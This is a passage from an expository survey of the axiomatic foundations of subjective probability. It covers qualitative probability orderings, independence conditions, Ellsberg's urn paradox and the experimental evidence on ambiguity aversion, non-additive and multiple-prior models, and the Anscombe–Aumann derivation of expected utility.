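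Suppose runner 1 has probability 0.4 and runners 2, 3 and 4 have 0.2 each. This ordering satisfies both of Luce's conditions. Beginning with runner 2, one can form the sequence

{2}, {2,3}, {2,3,4}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,3,4}.

The fourth event consists of {1,2}, which is a copy of {2,3,4}, and {3}, which is a copy of {2}. It takes five copies of {2} to reach the certain event, so runner 2 has probability 1/5. Runner 1 ties with {2,3} and therefore has probability 2/5.

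The solvability axiom is much less natural than de Finetti's postulates, and it excludes some orderings that already have exactly one measure. In one such ordering, Alba has probability 1/2 and Berta and Carla have 1/4 each. Let A be Alba's victory, B and D Berta's, and C Carla's. The axiom requires an event as probable as "Alba or Berta" that contains two incompatible events of probability 1/4. The only events that probable are "Alba or Berta" and "Alba or Carla", and each contains only one event of probability 1/4, so the axiom fails. Suppes and Zanotti note that Luce's axiom is weaker than Koopman's or Savage's partitions, but cite it as an example of how hard it is to find simple conditions on comparisons of events.

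### Comparing sums

Suppes and Zanotti found simpler conditions by ordering sums of events, which are like collections of betting tickets that each pay one prize. Suppes lists their five axioms. The ordering of collections is complete and transitive. A certain prize ranks above no prize, and no collection ranks below an empty one. Adding the same tickets to two collections never changes their order. The last axiom is Archimedean: if one collection ranks above another, then whatever fixed collections one adds to the two sides, enough copies of the higher one outweigh the same number of copies of the lower one.

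If Alba's probability is 0.40, five tickets on her are exactly as good as two certain prizes, and if it is 0.45, they are better. In general, her probability is the least upper bound of the fractions m/n for which n tickets on Alba rank at least as high as m certain prizes. The probabilities are additive because a ticket on Alba and a ticket on Berta together pay the same as a ticket on "Alba or Berta".

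The axioms also exclude the five-runner ordering that has no agreeing measure. Its four better tickets have the same sum as its four worse ones, so under the axioms that sum would have to rank above itself.

The theorem covers finite and infinite sets of states, and no weaker conditions on sums would suffice. It requires the person to compare expected numbers of prizes rather than just events. Her answers measure her beliefs only if a fifth bicycle is worth as much to her as the first. In his comment on Fishburn, Suppes defends expectation as the more familiar idea. People say how much rain they expect over the next eight hours without having a probability for each possible amount, and Thomas Bayes defined probability in terms of expectation in the eighteenth century.

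### An unrelated random device

In his textbook *Optimal Statistical Decisions* (1970), the American statistician Morris DeGroot kept comparisons of events and added one auxiliary experiment. The experiment produces a number between 0 and 1, and the person considers any two intervals of the same length equally likely to contain it. DeGroot also assumed monotone continuity. It follows that the person judges every event to be exactly as likely as the number falling between 0 and some x, and this x is the event's probability.

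A spinning pointer also works. If a person is indifferent between a bet on Alba and a bet that the pointer will stop in a given 153-degree sector, Alba's probability is 153/360 = 0.425.

This reading does not require the pointer to be stochastically independent of the race. Even if a gust of wind could affect both, the person would only be comparing how probable two events are. If she also ranks events that combine the two experiments, independence can help guarantee that a measure exists.

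Suppose we add a lottery with four equally probable tickets to the five-runner race, and the person considers the lottery unrelated to the race. For each runner, she thinks "ticket 1 is drawn and this runner wins" is as probable as the same event with ticket 2, 3 or 4. She can then attach one of her four comparisons to each ticket.

| Ticket drawn | First bet pays if the winner is | Second bet pays if the winner is |
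|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 5 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 1, 3 or 4 |

The first bet is better for every ticket, so by de Finetti's rule (4′) it is better overall. But each bet pays on two of the four tickets if runner 1, 3 or 4 wins, and on one ticket if runner 2 or 5 wins. The two bets must therefore tie, which is a contradiction. The same method turns any violation of Scott's cancellation condition into a violation of the additivity postulate, given a lottery with enough tickets. So if a person can join her ordering of a finite race to unrelated lotteries of every size, that ordering must have an agreeing measure.

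Mark Kaplan and Terrence Fine asked in 1977 when two orderings can be joined in this way. Regoli reports that some pairs cannot be joined in any ordering that satisfies the postulates, even if the two experiments are allowed to be related. Every ordering consistent with a probability measure can be joined to every other ordering, and so can some orderings that are not consistent with one. Kaplan and Fine also proved that a person can treat an experiment as repeatable any number of times, with independent and identical repetitions, if and only if her ordering is consistent with a probability measure.

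Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023), in *About Subjective Probability*, go further and use independence to derive additivity. Their states combine the outcome of an experiment such as the race with the outcome of a device whose probabilities are objective. They assume that every event in the race ties with some event on the device. Two axioms govern the combined bets:

- Dominance: if two bets are equally good for each possible winner, they are equally good overall.
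- Independence: suppose a race event ties with a device event, and the latter is stochastically independent of a further device event H. The person can then replace the race event with the device event in the part of a bet that depends on H occurring. What the bet pays if H does not occur makes no difference.

Suppose Alba's victory is judged as probable as a sector covering 40 per cent of a dial, Berta's as probable as a sector covering 35 per cent, and "Alba or Berta" as probable as some sector G. The proof also requires an event with probability 1/2 that is stochastically independent of all three sectors, such as a fair coin landing heads.

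1. By the independence axiom, "heads, and Alba or Berta wins" ties with "heads, and the pointer stops in G".
2. By dominance, "heads, and Alba or Berta wins" also ties with "heads and Alba wins, or tails and Berta wins". If Berta wins, one bet pays on heads and the other on tails, which are equally good. For any other winner, the two bets pay in the same cases.
3. By independence, the person can replace Alba's victory in the last bet with the 40 per cent sector, and Berta's with the 35 per cent sector.
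4. The resulting bet depends only on the device and wins with probability 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.375. It ties with "heads, and the pointer stops in G", which has half the probability of G. So G covers 75 per cent of the dial.

The probabilities of the two victories therefore add. Someone who ranks both "Alba wins" and "Alba does not win" equal to 40 tickets out of 100 violates the independence axiom. A bet on "heads and Alba wins, or tails and she does not" pays with probability 1/2 whatever Alba does, but by the third step it would be worth only 0.40.

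Bastianello and Vergopoulos acknowledge that part of their independence axiom resembles an additivity condition, since it lets the person add any bet that pays only when H does not occur. They therefore still rely on additivity, but apply it to the combined bets. They also take the device's probabilities as given. De Finetti recognized no objective probabilities, but he could have read these numbers as the person's own judgments that equal sectors are equally probable.

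### Independent repetitions

Luce and Narens (1978), in *Qualitative independence in probability theory*, treated independence as something that a person judges directly. Their theory has two basic relations, the probability ordering and a relation A ⊥ B, which means that she considers A and B independent. Regoli gives the main condition that links the two relations. If A ⊥ B, C ⊥ D and A ∼ C, then

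B ≽ D implies A∩B ≽ C∩D.

Multiplication requires this condition, since multiplying two probabilities by the same number does not reverse their order. In the earlier example of a dry Saturday and a dry Sunday, two measures fitted the same ordering. If the person also judges the two days independent, this rules out the measure that assigns a probability of 27/36 to both days being dry, because it violates the product rule. Many other measures still fit. The condition alone does not guarantee that any measure both agrees with the ordering and satisfies the product rule, so Luce and Narens added solvability and Archimedean conditions.

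As Suppes explains, their axioms describe an experiment that one can repeat independently without limit. These repetitions can replace a lottery as a measuring scale. Suppose the race takes place 100 times. If Alba's probability of winning each race is 0.40, she has about a 30 per cent chance of winning at least 43 races. If it is 0.45, she has about a 69 per cent chance. When the person says whether Alba is more likely to win at least 43 races or fewer, the answer therefore rules out one of these two probabilities. A long enough series can distinguish any two probabilities, however close.

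De Finetti objected to assuming that repetitions are independent, because a person who assumes this cannot learn from experience. If she thinks the races are independent, 50 straight victories by Alba give her no reason to expect another. He preferred to assume that repetitions are exchangeable, which means that the probability of a particular sequence of wins and losses depends only on how many wins it contains, not on their order. Draws from an urn without replacement are exchangeable but not independent.

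If the races are exchangeable but not independent, the series does not correctly measure the probability of a single victory. Suppose a person is 60 per cent confident that Alba is a weak runner, who wins each race with probability 0.30, and 40 per cent confident that she is a strong one, who wins with probability 0.70. The person's probability that Alba wins any given race is then 0.46. But the person gives only about a 40 per cent probability to at least 43 victories in 100 races, so someone who assumed independence would conclude that the probability for a single race was below 0.43. A pointer avoids this difficulty because its spins, unlike repeated races, provide no evidence about Alba.

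### Which events are independent

None of Savage's postulates concerns stochastic independence, although the single measure they yield determines which events are independent. Mongin (2019), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and Stochastic Independence*, considers this a serious gap because so much of probability theory depends on independence. Savage himself had wished for "a simple qualitative personal description of independence between events".

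Mongin's example is a farmer who must decide how much corn to plant without knowing the weather or the demand at harvest. Each state combines one kind of weather with one level of demand, and each act assigns an amount of money to every state. Mongin requires the farmer's preferences to be complete and transitive given the weather, when only demand is uncertain, and given demand, when only the weather is uncertain. He also requires her preferences to be the same whichever kind of weather is given, and the same whichever level of demand is given.

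A farmer who thinks wet summers go with high demand and dry summers with low demand violates this condition. In a wet summer, she would rather receive 1,000 euros if demand is high than if it is low, and in a dry summer she would prefer the reverse. If her preferences did not change with the weather, learning about the weather would not help her bet on demand. The condition therefore expresses independence as a lack of useful information, whatever causes weather and demand.

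Mongin also assumes that the farmer's overall preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that she prefers more money in every state. He proves that she then ranks acts by subjective expected utility, with

P(s, t) = p(s)q(t)

for weather s and demand t. The measures p and q are unique and give every kind of weather and every level of demand a positive probability. The requirements on her conditional preferences first make the value of an act a sum with one term for each state. Because her preferences are the same for all weather and all demand, these terms must all be multiples of one utility function, and the multiples have the form p(s)q(t).

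The theorem needs only two kinds of weather and two levels of demand, but like Ramsey's construction it needs a rich set of prizes, so the farmer must compare acts that pay any amounts of money. Mongin prefers this to theories that start from lotteries with known probabilities, because deriving probabilities from other probabilities looks circular to him. In 1991, Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel had used a similar condition on preferences in a theory that starts from such lotteries.

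But the theorem requires the farmer to treat weather and demand as independent, although a rational person may well think they are related. Mongin therefore proves another theorem in which payments also differ by date. If the farmer's preferences among payments at each date are complete and transitive, she has a unique probability for every combination of weather and demand, and the two may be related. Weather and demand become independent only if her preferences must also stay the same whatever the weather, which implies that they stay the same whatever the demand.

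A farmer's preferences may also change with the weather for reasons unrelated to information. For example, a dry summer may leave her so short of money that she avoids risks she would otherwise take, even if she thinks the weather gives no information about demand. Mongin excludes such cases by assumption, as is usual in theories of subjective expected utility, and admits that this limits where the theory applies.

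## Ellsberg's urns and preferences that violate additivity, from 1961

The American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg questioned de Finetti's additivity postulate, which most researchers who looked for conditions to add to it took for granted. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he described situations in which many reasonable people do not want to obey Savage's postulates, and argued that nobody can infer probabilities, even approximately, from their choices in these situations.

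### The three-colour urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Before drawing one ball, a person chooses between bets that pay 100 dollars or nothing.

| Bet on | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

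Many people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Writing R, B and Y for the three colours, we have

R ≻ B and B∪Y ≻ R∪Y.

Yellow is incompatible with both red and black, so de Finetti's postulate requires R∪Y ≻ B∪Y if R ≻ B, but adding yellow to both sides reverses the comparison. An agreeing measure would need P(R) > P(B) and also P(B) + P(Y) > P(R) + P(Y), which is impossible. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. A smaller group prefers black to red and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", which violates the postulate in the other direction.

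An almost agreeing measure still exists for these preferences, because a probability of 1/3 for each colour makes both comparisons ties. But suppose the person would also rather bet on 25 tickets in a 90-ticket lottery than on black, and likewise for yellow, while "black or yellow" ties with 60 tickets. An almost agreeing measure could then give black and yellow at most 25/90 each, or 50/90 together, but would have to give their union 60/90, so no such measure exists. The strength of the preference for red therefore matters, as well as how many people have it.

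### How often people choose this way

Ellsberg's own evidence came from hypothetical questions he put to colleagues and seminar audiences, and he reported no percentages. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu obeyed the postulates, Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully, and the statistician Howard Raiffa tended to violate them but felt guilty about it. Savage himself violated them when Ellsberg tested him in 1958, and stood by his choices. Ellsberg wanted to know whether thoughtful people would maintain such preferences after reflection. A few examples can show that some people do, but cannot establish how common such people are.

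The share of subjects who showed Ellsberg's pattern varied widely in later experiments. *Ambiguity Attitudes* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2012) reports 10 per cent in a 1968 experiment and 15 of 19 subjects in a 1979 experiment. In the 1979 experiment, the number fell to 6 of 19 when the known probability was 1/4 instead of 1/3.

Charness and colleagues ran their own experiment with 272 students. Each of six envelopes held 36 slips, 9 to 14 of them red and the rest green or blue. The students bet on red, green or blue for each envelope, and won 10 dollars if their bet on one randomly selected envelope was correct. A student who bets on red when there are only 11 red slips cannot be following a probability measure that matches the known numbers. Green and blue together have 25 slips, so at least one of them must have a probability of 12.5/36 or more, compared with 11/36 for red.

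Only 22 students, or 8 per cent, consistently preferred red in this way. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion. Another 164, or 60 per cent, chose as if they thought green and blue equally probable. A further 32 avoided red even when it was the better bet, and the remaining 54 followed no consistent pattern.

Charness and colleagues suspected that subjects in other experiments feared a trick, because an experimenter who names the rival colour may also have put few slips of that colour in the envelope. They therefore ran a second experiment, in which 132 students chose between red and blue and then between red and green. In each round, about 24 per cent preferred red even when it had only 11 slips. Someone who did so in only one round may have thought the rival colour in that round was rare. The 25 students who did so in both rounds, 19 per cent of the total, are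 better evidence against additivity.

Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, tested both of Ellsberg's comparisons with decks of red, black and white cards. They varied the share of red cards to find the share r₁ at which each subject was indifferent between betting on red and on black, and the share r₂ at which she was indifferent between betting on "red or white" and on "black or white". Additivity requires r₁ = r₂. If r₁ is 0.28 and r₂ is 0.38, she shows Ellsberg's pattern for any share of red between them, including 1/3.

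To reduce suspicion, the experimenters showed the subjects how they would prepare and shuffle the decks. In two of three laboratory versions, the distributions of r₁ and r₂ did not differ significantly, and in the third they differed only at the 10 per cent level. Treating black and white as equally probable predicted the choices better than any rival theory. This comparison could miss individuals who depart from additivity in opposite directions, but it does not support the view that most people share Ellsberg's preferences.

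The most detailed recent evidence comes from an investment experiment from 2014, which Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed in *Ever since Ellsberg*. Each of 154 people divided a budget among three assets 50 times, at changing prices. Each asset paid in a different state. One state had a known probability of 1/3, like red in Ellsberg's urn, and the other two had a combined probability of 2/3, like black and yellow. An investor who dislikes unknown odds can buy equal amounts of the two uncertain assets, so that the payoff is the same in either of those two states.

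A theory that can give unequal weights to the better and worse of the two uncertain states fitted best for 42.9 per cent of the subjects. A single measure with equal probabilities fitted best for 44.8 per cent, and the two fitted equally well for the rest. Even a slight difference in fit decides which group a person belongs to. On average, the subjects gave only a little extra weight to the worse state. Their choices also came about as close to expected utility as those of 168 other people who knew all three probabilities. Unknown odds therefore explain some of the departures from Savage's theory, but people who know the odds depart from it too.

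Ambiguity aversion also depends on other features of the experiment. Charness and colleagues cite a finding by Craig Fox and Amos Tversky that it disappears when people evaluate only one kind of bet, although a later study found that it only shrinks. Chen points out in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* that in a typical experiment somebody else knows what is in the urn. When nobody did, the subjects preferred the unknown odds. However, *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle* reports that violations of Savage's theory did not become less common when subjects could learn about the odds.

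The figures of 8, 19 and 43 per cent measure different things, so they cannot be combined into one estimate. They suggest that a substantial minority of people have preferences that violate additivity, and that the size of this minority depends strongly on the experimental design.

### The case for calling it a mistake

Savage used his postulates to check his own decisions. Pawitan and Lee recall that when one of his choices in a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais violated the postulates, he corrected it. But he never published a full reply to Ellsberg. He wrote to de Finetti in 1962 that there might be "a grain of truth" in Ellsberg's argument, but he found it hard to think clearly about it. A year later he told the economist William Fellner that his assumptions might be unsatisfactory, but he did not know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic ones.

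Raiffa gave a more direct answer in 1961. He compared two options that depend on the toss of a fair coin. The first gives a person the bet on red if the coin lands heads and the bet on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. The second gives her the bet on black if it lands heads and the bet on "red or yellow" if it lands tails.

| Ball | First option wins on | Second option wins on |
|---|---|---|
| red | heads | tails |
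| black | tails | heads |
| yellow | tails | tails |

Whichever ball is drawn, each option wins with probability 1/2, so she has no reason to prefer either. Yet whether the coin lands heads or tails, the first option gives her the bet she prefers.

Ellsberg replied that Raiffa had changed the problem. They disagree about whether someone who prefers one bet if the coin lands heads and another if it lands tails must also prefer the combination of the two. A person who dislikes unknown odds can deny that she must, because the coin turns two bets with unknown odds into one with known odds. Raiffa's argument therefore works only if she judges each side of the coin separately. The same is true of the argument that she can lose money by exchanging tickets, as in the race.

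Charness and colleagues use a coin in a simpler way. Suppose the person tosses it to decide whether to bet on black or yellow. If the urn holds b black balls, she wins with probability

½ × b/90 + ½ × (60 − b)/90 = 1/3,

whatever b is. This is exactly her chance with red, so she should not pay extra for red. The argument is convincing when she may choose between black and yellow, as in the experiment where only 8 per cent were averse to ambiguity. It does not help her if black is the only alternative to red.

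Experiments that ask many questions and pay for one at random can have the same effect as the coin. A subject who chooses black over red in one question and yellow over red in another has in effect made the bet with known odds. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, estimate that about half of ambiguity-averse subjects combine their choices in this way, so such experiments may understate the aversion. Combining choices is unlikely to explain everything Binmore and colleagues found, because they removed the questions that made this strategy easiest and saw no significant change from the preceding version of their experiment.

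If ambiguity aversion were simply a mistake, discussion should reduce it. Charness and colleagues let their subjects talk in pairs before choosing again. When subjects who treated the unknown colours as equally probable talked with people who sought unknown odds or chose inconsistently, more people switched to the equal-probability view than away from it. But when they talked with people averse to ambiguity, nine averse subjects adopted the equal-probability view and ten subjects became averse. The numbers are small, but there is no sign that averse people tend to give way to someone who disagrees.

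### The case for calling it reasonable

On the other reading, a person with little information has good reason to be cautious. She need not expect the worst, but Ellsberg thought many people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply. Suppose someone would garden for one hour for each ball she can count on to win her a bicycle. She would garden for 30 hours for a bet on red, but only 15 for a bet on black and 15 for a bet on yellow, though she knows that black and yellow balls together number 60.

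| She gets the bicycle if the ball is | Hours of gardening |
|---|---|
| red | 30 |
| black | 15 |
| yellow | 15 |
| red or yellow | 45 |
| black or yellow | 60 |

This person rejects the third step of de Finetti's argument from sacrifices. He assumed that if she would give up at least as much for red as for black, she would still do so when she was already sure of getting the bicycle on yellow. But once she has yellow, she would give up another 30 hours to add red and another 45 to add black. Adding black protects her if there are few yellow balls, because there are then more black ones, while adding red gives no such protection. The value she places on an event therefore depends on which other events she has already covered.

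The argument for de Finetti's step was that when yellow is added to both bets, the choice between them matters only if the ball is not yellow. Suppose the person bets on "black or yellow", draws a ball and learns only that it is not yellow. If she still allows for between 15 and 45 black balls, the probability of red is now between 30/75 = 0.40 and 30/45 = 0.67, and that of black is between 15/45 = 0.33 and 45/75 = 0.60. Judging by the worst case, she would now pay to exchange black for red, which would reverse her original choice.

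This objection is harder to answer than Raiffa's because it concerns a single bet and does not require her to ignore how several bets combine. She can answer it by keeping to her plan, but then she chooses black over red because the ball might have been yellow, even though she knows it is not.

### Non-additive measures and sets of measures

Ellsberg also proposed a rule for such choices, in which a bet's value is a weighted average of the best estimate of its probability of winning and the lowest possible value of that probability. If the best estimate is 1/3 for each colour and both weights are 1/2, black is worth ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 0 = 1/6, and "red or yellow" is worth ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/2. These are the gardener's numbers divided by 90. Savage had derived expected utility from postulates about preferences, but Ellsberg did not derive his rule that way.

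David Schmeidler published such a derivation in 1989. He replaced probability with a capacity v, which assigns 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain event, and never gives an event a smaller number than any part of it. A capacity need not be additive. In the urn, we can set

v(R) = 1/3, v(B) = v(Y) = 1/6, v(R∪B) = v(R∪Y) = 1/2, v(B∪Y) = 2/3.

Black and yellow are each assigned 1/6, which sums to 1/3, but "black or yellow" is assigned 2/3. Red ranks above black (1/3 to 1/6), and "black or yellow" ranks above "red or yellow" (2/3 to 1/2).

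For acts with more than two consequences, order the events from the best consequence to the worst. If the utilities are u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ … ≥ uₙ on E₁, …, Eₙ, the value of the act is

V(f) = u₁v(E₁) + u₂[v(E₁∪E₂) − v(E₁)] + … + uₙ[1 − v(E₁∪…∪Eₙ₋₁)].

Each event's weight is the increase in v when that event is added to the events with better consequences. For example, an act with utility 10 on black, 4 on yellow and 0 on red has value 10 × 1/6 + 4 × (2/3 − 1/6) ≈ 3.67. Yellow has a weight of 1/2 here, although v(yellow) is only 1/6. If v is additive, each weight is the event's own probability, and the formula becomes expected utility.

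Schmeidler's main axiom concerns mixtures of acts. In each state, a mixture gives the consequence of one act or the other with known probabilities. Expected utility requires that mixing two acts with the same third act never reverse a preference. Schmeidler required this only when there is no pair of states where one of the three acts gives a better consequence in the first state and another gives a better consequence in the second. A bet on red gives its better consequence if red is drawn, and a bet on yellow if yellow is drawn, so his axiom allows Ellsberg's reversal. His axioms together determine exactly one capacity, which need not be additive.

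In the same year, Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler kept additive measures but allowed a person to have a whole set C of them. She rates an act by its lowest expected utility over the set:

V(f) = min over P in C of [P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + … + P(sₙ)u(f(sₙ))].

For the urn, let C contain every measure that gives red 1/3, black between 1/6 and 1/2, and yellow the rest.

| Bet on | Probability of winning across C | Minimum |
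|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 1/6 to 1/2 | 1/6 |
| red or yellow | 1/2 to 5/6 | 1/2 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The minima equal the capacity's values. The two theories also agree on every other act in this example because the capacity is convex, meaning that v(A∪B) + v(A∩B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for any two events A and B. They can disagree when the capacity is not convex, as with people who prefer bets with unknown odds.

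Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, mixing two acts with the same constant act preserves the preference between them, and a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. In the urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 1/6. An equal mixture of the two wins with probability 1/2 if the ball is black or yellow, so it is worth 1/3, the value that Charness and colleagues obtain with their coin. But the theory describes a coin tossed after the draw. If the person tosses the coin before the draw, she ends up with an ordinary bet on one colour, worth 1/6.

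The axioms determine a single closed and convex set C, where convex means that the set contains every weighted average of its members. More flexible versions do not determine even a single set. Dembo and colleagues consider a rule that gives weight α to the lowest expected utility and 1 − α to the highest. A person whose weights are 1/2 on the worse uncertain state, 1/3 on the known one and 1/6 on the better uncertain state may have α = 1 and the set C above, or she may have α = 3/4 and allow any division of the remaining 2/3 probability between the two uncertain states. Both descriptions produce the same choices, so her choices do not separate the measures she considers possible from her attitude towards them.

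Neither theory explains every preference for known odds. *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2023) reports an experiment with 708 Americans in which the bet with unknown odds always gave at least as good a chance of winning as the bet with known odds. Suppose an urn holds only red and blue balls, and a person wins if two draws, with the first ball put back, give the same colour. If the proportion of red is p, the chance of winning is p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 1/2. Judging the bet by its minimum chance of winning therefore gives no reason to prefer a known chance of 1/2. About half of the subjects nevertheless preferred the known odds, which is difficult to defend as caution. The experimenters did not attribute this preference mainly to misunderstanding.

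Ambiguity aversion may also depend on the prize. Ozbek (2026), in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, cites experiments in which it varies with the size of the stakes or weakens as people become better off. The paper proposes a model in which both perceived ambiguity and attitudes towards it can change with the level of utility. De Finetti assumed that a person would rank events the same way for any advantage V. If a larger prize can turn indifference between red and black into a preference for red, that assumption fails along with additivity.

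### Where additivity survives

Someone with Ellsberg's preferences may still treat some events additively. In 2001, Larry Epstein and Jiankang Zhang proposed a way to identify these events from that person's choices. Their test for an event T compares two acts that have the same consequence if T occurs. The acts differ only in which of two incompatible events outside T leads to the better of two consequences. T is unambiguous if changing the common consequence on T never reverses the preference between two such acts, and if the same holds for the complement of T.

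Yellow fails this test. The person prefers the prize on red to the prize on black when yellow pays nothing, but prefers it on black when yellow also pays the prize. Black fails in the same way. Red passes because she is indifferent between the prize on black and the prize on yellow whatever red pays, and the complement of red also passes. Her unambiguous events are therefore red, "black or yellow", the certain event and the impossible event. The values of red and its complement, 1/3 and 2/3, add to 1.

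Four events are too few to determine a measure from comparisons alone. Epstein and Zhang therefore assume that a person can divide unambiguous events finely, much as Savage did for all events, and they obtain a single probability measure on them. But these events need not form an algebra. Suppose another urn holds 100 balls, each black, red, green or white, of which 50 are black or red and 50 are black or green. Drawing a ball from either pair of colours is an unambiguous event, but the intersection of the two events, drawing a black ball, is ambiguous because the number of black balls can be anything from 0 to 50. So the comparisons must determine the probabilities without the intersections that de Finetti assumed.

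The economists Chew Soo Hong and Jacob Sagi returned to equal partitions in 2006. They started from exchangeable events. Two events are exchangeable if a person does not mind swapping their consequences, whatever she receives if neither happens. In Ellsberg's urn, black and yellow are exchangeable, but red and black are not, even if her best guess is that there are 30 balls of each color. Chew and Sagi rank A at least as high as B if the part of A outside B contains an event exchangeable with the part of B outside A. Adding an event incompatible with both A and B to each of them leaves these parts unchanged, so the additivity postulate holds by definition.

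The real assumptions are then about which events a person can compare.

- Of any two incompatible events, one contains a part exchangeable with the other.
- There is no infinite sequence of incompatible, exchangeable events that are not null.
- If E is exchangeable with F, no part of E is exchangeable with F enlarged by a non-null event.

Chew and Sagi prove, without assuming expected utility, that exactly one finitely additive measure then agrees with the ranking. The measure either has no atoms, so she can divide the possibilities into any number of equally probable parts, or consists of finitely many equally probable atoms. Their exchangeable events serve the same purpose as de Finetti's lottery tickets, but the test for exchangeability is stricter than a comparison of two bets.

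The first assumption fails for Ellsberg's urn, because neither red nor black contains a part exchangeable with the other. In 2008 Chew and Sagi therefore applied the method separately to smaller collections of events. This helps with Ellsberg's other example, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins, but they regard red and black as exchangeable within each urn, so each colour has probability 1/2. Each urn thus has its own additive measure, but the two measures do not explain the preference for the first urn.

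The explanation may be that she prefers some sources of uncertainty to others, as Keynes thought, or that she gives extra weight to unfavourable proportions of balls, as Ellsberg thought. In two experiments, Chew, Miao and Zhong (2023), in *Ellsberg Meets Keynes at an Urn*, found that people's attitudes to the two kinds of uncertainty were substantially linked. This suggests that the explanations have something in common, and that a person's dislike of an unknown urn may extend to other sources of uncertainty whose possible outcomes she regards as exchangeable.

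## Later axiomatizations of subjective expected utility, 1963 to 2026

Ellsberg's examples led some authors to give up additivity. Others kept it and looked for simpler or more general ways to reach Savage's result, a single probability measure combined with a utility function. Savage's proof is long and requires infinitely many states. *A Single-Stage Approach to Anscombe and Aumann's Expected Utility* (Sarin and Wakker, 1996) lists five attempts to simplify the derivation with a randomizing device such as a roulette wheel. The statistician Francis Anscombe and the mathematician Robert Aumann made the most influential of these attempts in 1963.

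### Horse races and roulette wheels

Anscombe and Aumann distinguished two meanings of "probability". The first is roughly plausibility, and the second is a physical quantity that one can estimate by counting successes in repeated trials. They took physical probabilities as given and used them to define a person's subjective ones. They contrasted a roulette wheel, which has physical probabilities, with a horse race, which does not.

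Their acts assign a lottery to each state. In the race between Alba, Berta and Carla, an act might give a person a 50 per cent chance of a bicycle if Alba wins, a radio for certain if Berta wins, and nothing if Carla wins. She can also mix two acts f and g. In each state, the mixture αf + (1 − α)g gives her f's lottery with probability α and g's lottery with probability 1 − α.

Bastianello and Vergopoulos set out the five axioms that most authors now use, in a version largely due to Peter Fishburn:

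- The person can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive.
- Continuity: if f ≻ g ≻ h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g, and another is worse.
- Mixture independence: f ≽ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≽ αg + (1 − α)h, for every act h and every α above 0 and up to 1.
- Monotonicity: if f gives a lottery at least as good as g's in every state, then f ≽ g.
- She is not indifferent between all acts.

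Mixture independence does the work of de Finetti's additivity postulate. Let C be incompatible with A and with B, and write b(A) for a bet that pays a bicycle if A occurs and nothing otherwise. An equal mixture of b(A) and b(C) gives her half a chance of the bicycle if A or C occurs. An equal mixture of b(A∪C) and b(∅) gives her exactly the same. The following comparisons are therefore equivalent:

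1. b(A) ≽ b(B)
2. ½b(A) + ½b(C) ≽ ½b(B) + ½b(C)
3. ½b(A∪C) + ½b(∅) ≽ ½b(B∪C) + ½b(∅)
4. b(A∪C) ≽ b(B∪C)

The steps from line 1 to line 2 and from line 3 to line 4 use mixture independence. Lines 2 and 3 describe the same two acts.

### Why three states are enough

The axioms yield a probability for each runner in a few steps.

1. Preferences over acts satisfy the assumptions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. There is therefore a function V that ranks the acts and respects mixtures, so V(αf + (1 − α)g) = αV(f) + (1 − α)V(g). Choose the scale so that receiving nothing whoever wins has value 0 and receiving a bicycle whoever wins has value 1.
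2. Split an act f into three acts. The first pays f's lottery if Alba wins and nothing otherwise, and the other two do the same for Berta and Carla. Mixing the three in equal parts gives the person, in every state, a one-third chance of f's lottery. Mixing f itself with nothing, in the proportion 1 to 2, gives her the same. So V(f)/3 is one-third of the sum of the three values, and V(f) is their sum.
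3. Write u(x) for the value of receiving the lottery x whoever wins, and Vₐ(x) for the value of receiving it only if Alba wins. By monotonicity, Vₐ never reverses the ranking of lotteries by u. Both functions respect mixtures and give 0 to receiving nothing, so one must be a multiple of the other: Vₐ(x) = pₐu(x), where pₐ is not negative. The same holds for Berta and Carla.
4. Apply the sum to a bicycle whoever wins. Its value is 1, so pₐ + p_b + p_c = 1.

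The value of any act is therefore

V(f) = pₐu(f(a)) + p_b u(f(b)) + p_c u(f(c)),

which is its subjective expected utility. The same proof works for any finite number of states.

The wheel makes the measure unique. pₐ is the chance of winning a bicycle on the wheel that is exactly as good as getting a bicycle if Alba wins. Like de Finetti's lotteries, the wheel can be used to tell whether Alba's probability is 0.40 or 0.45. Savage had to find such fine gradations among the events themselves, so he needed infinitely many states. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* calls the theory intermediate because it needs lotteries with objective probabilities.

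In the original paper, Anscombe and Aumann assumed expected utility twice, once for lotteries over prizes and once for lotteries over acts. They linked the two with monotonicity and an assumption about timing. *Subjective Probability* explains the timing assumption as the person not caring whether the wheel spins before or after the race. Fishburn's version has no separate axiom for this, because it defines mixtures state by state, as if the spin always came last. Someone with Ellsberg's preferences cares about the order, since a coin toss protects her only if it comes after the draw from the urn.

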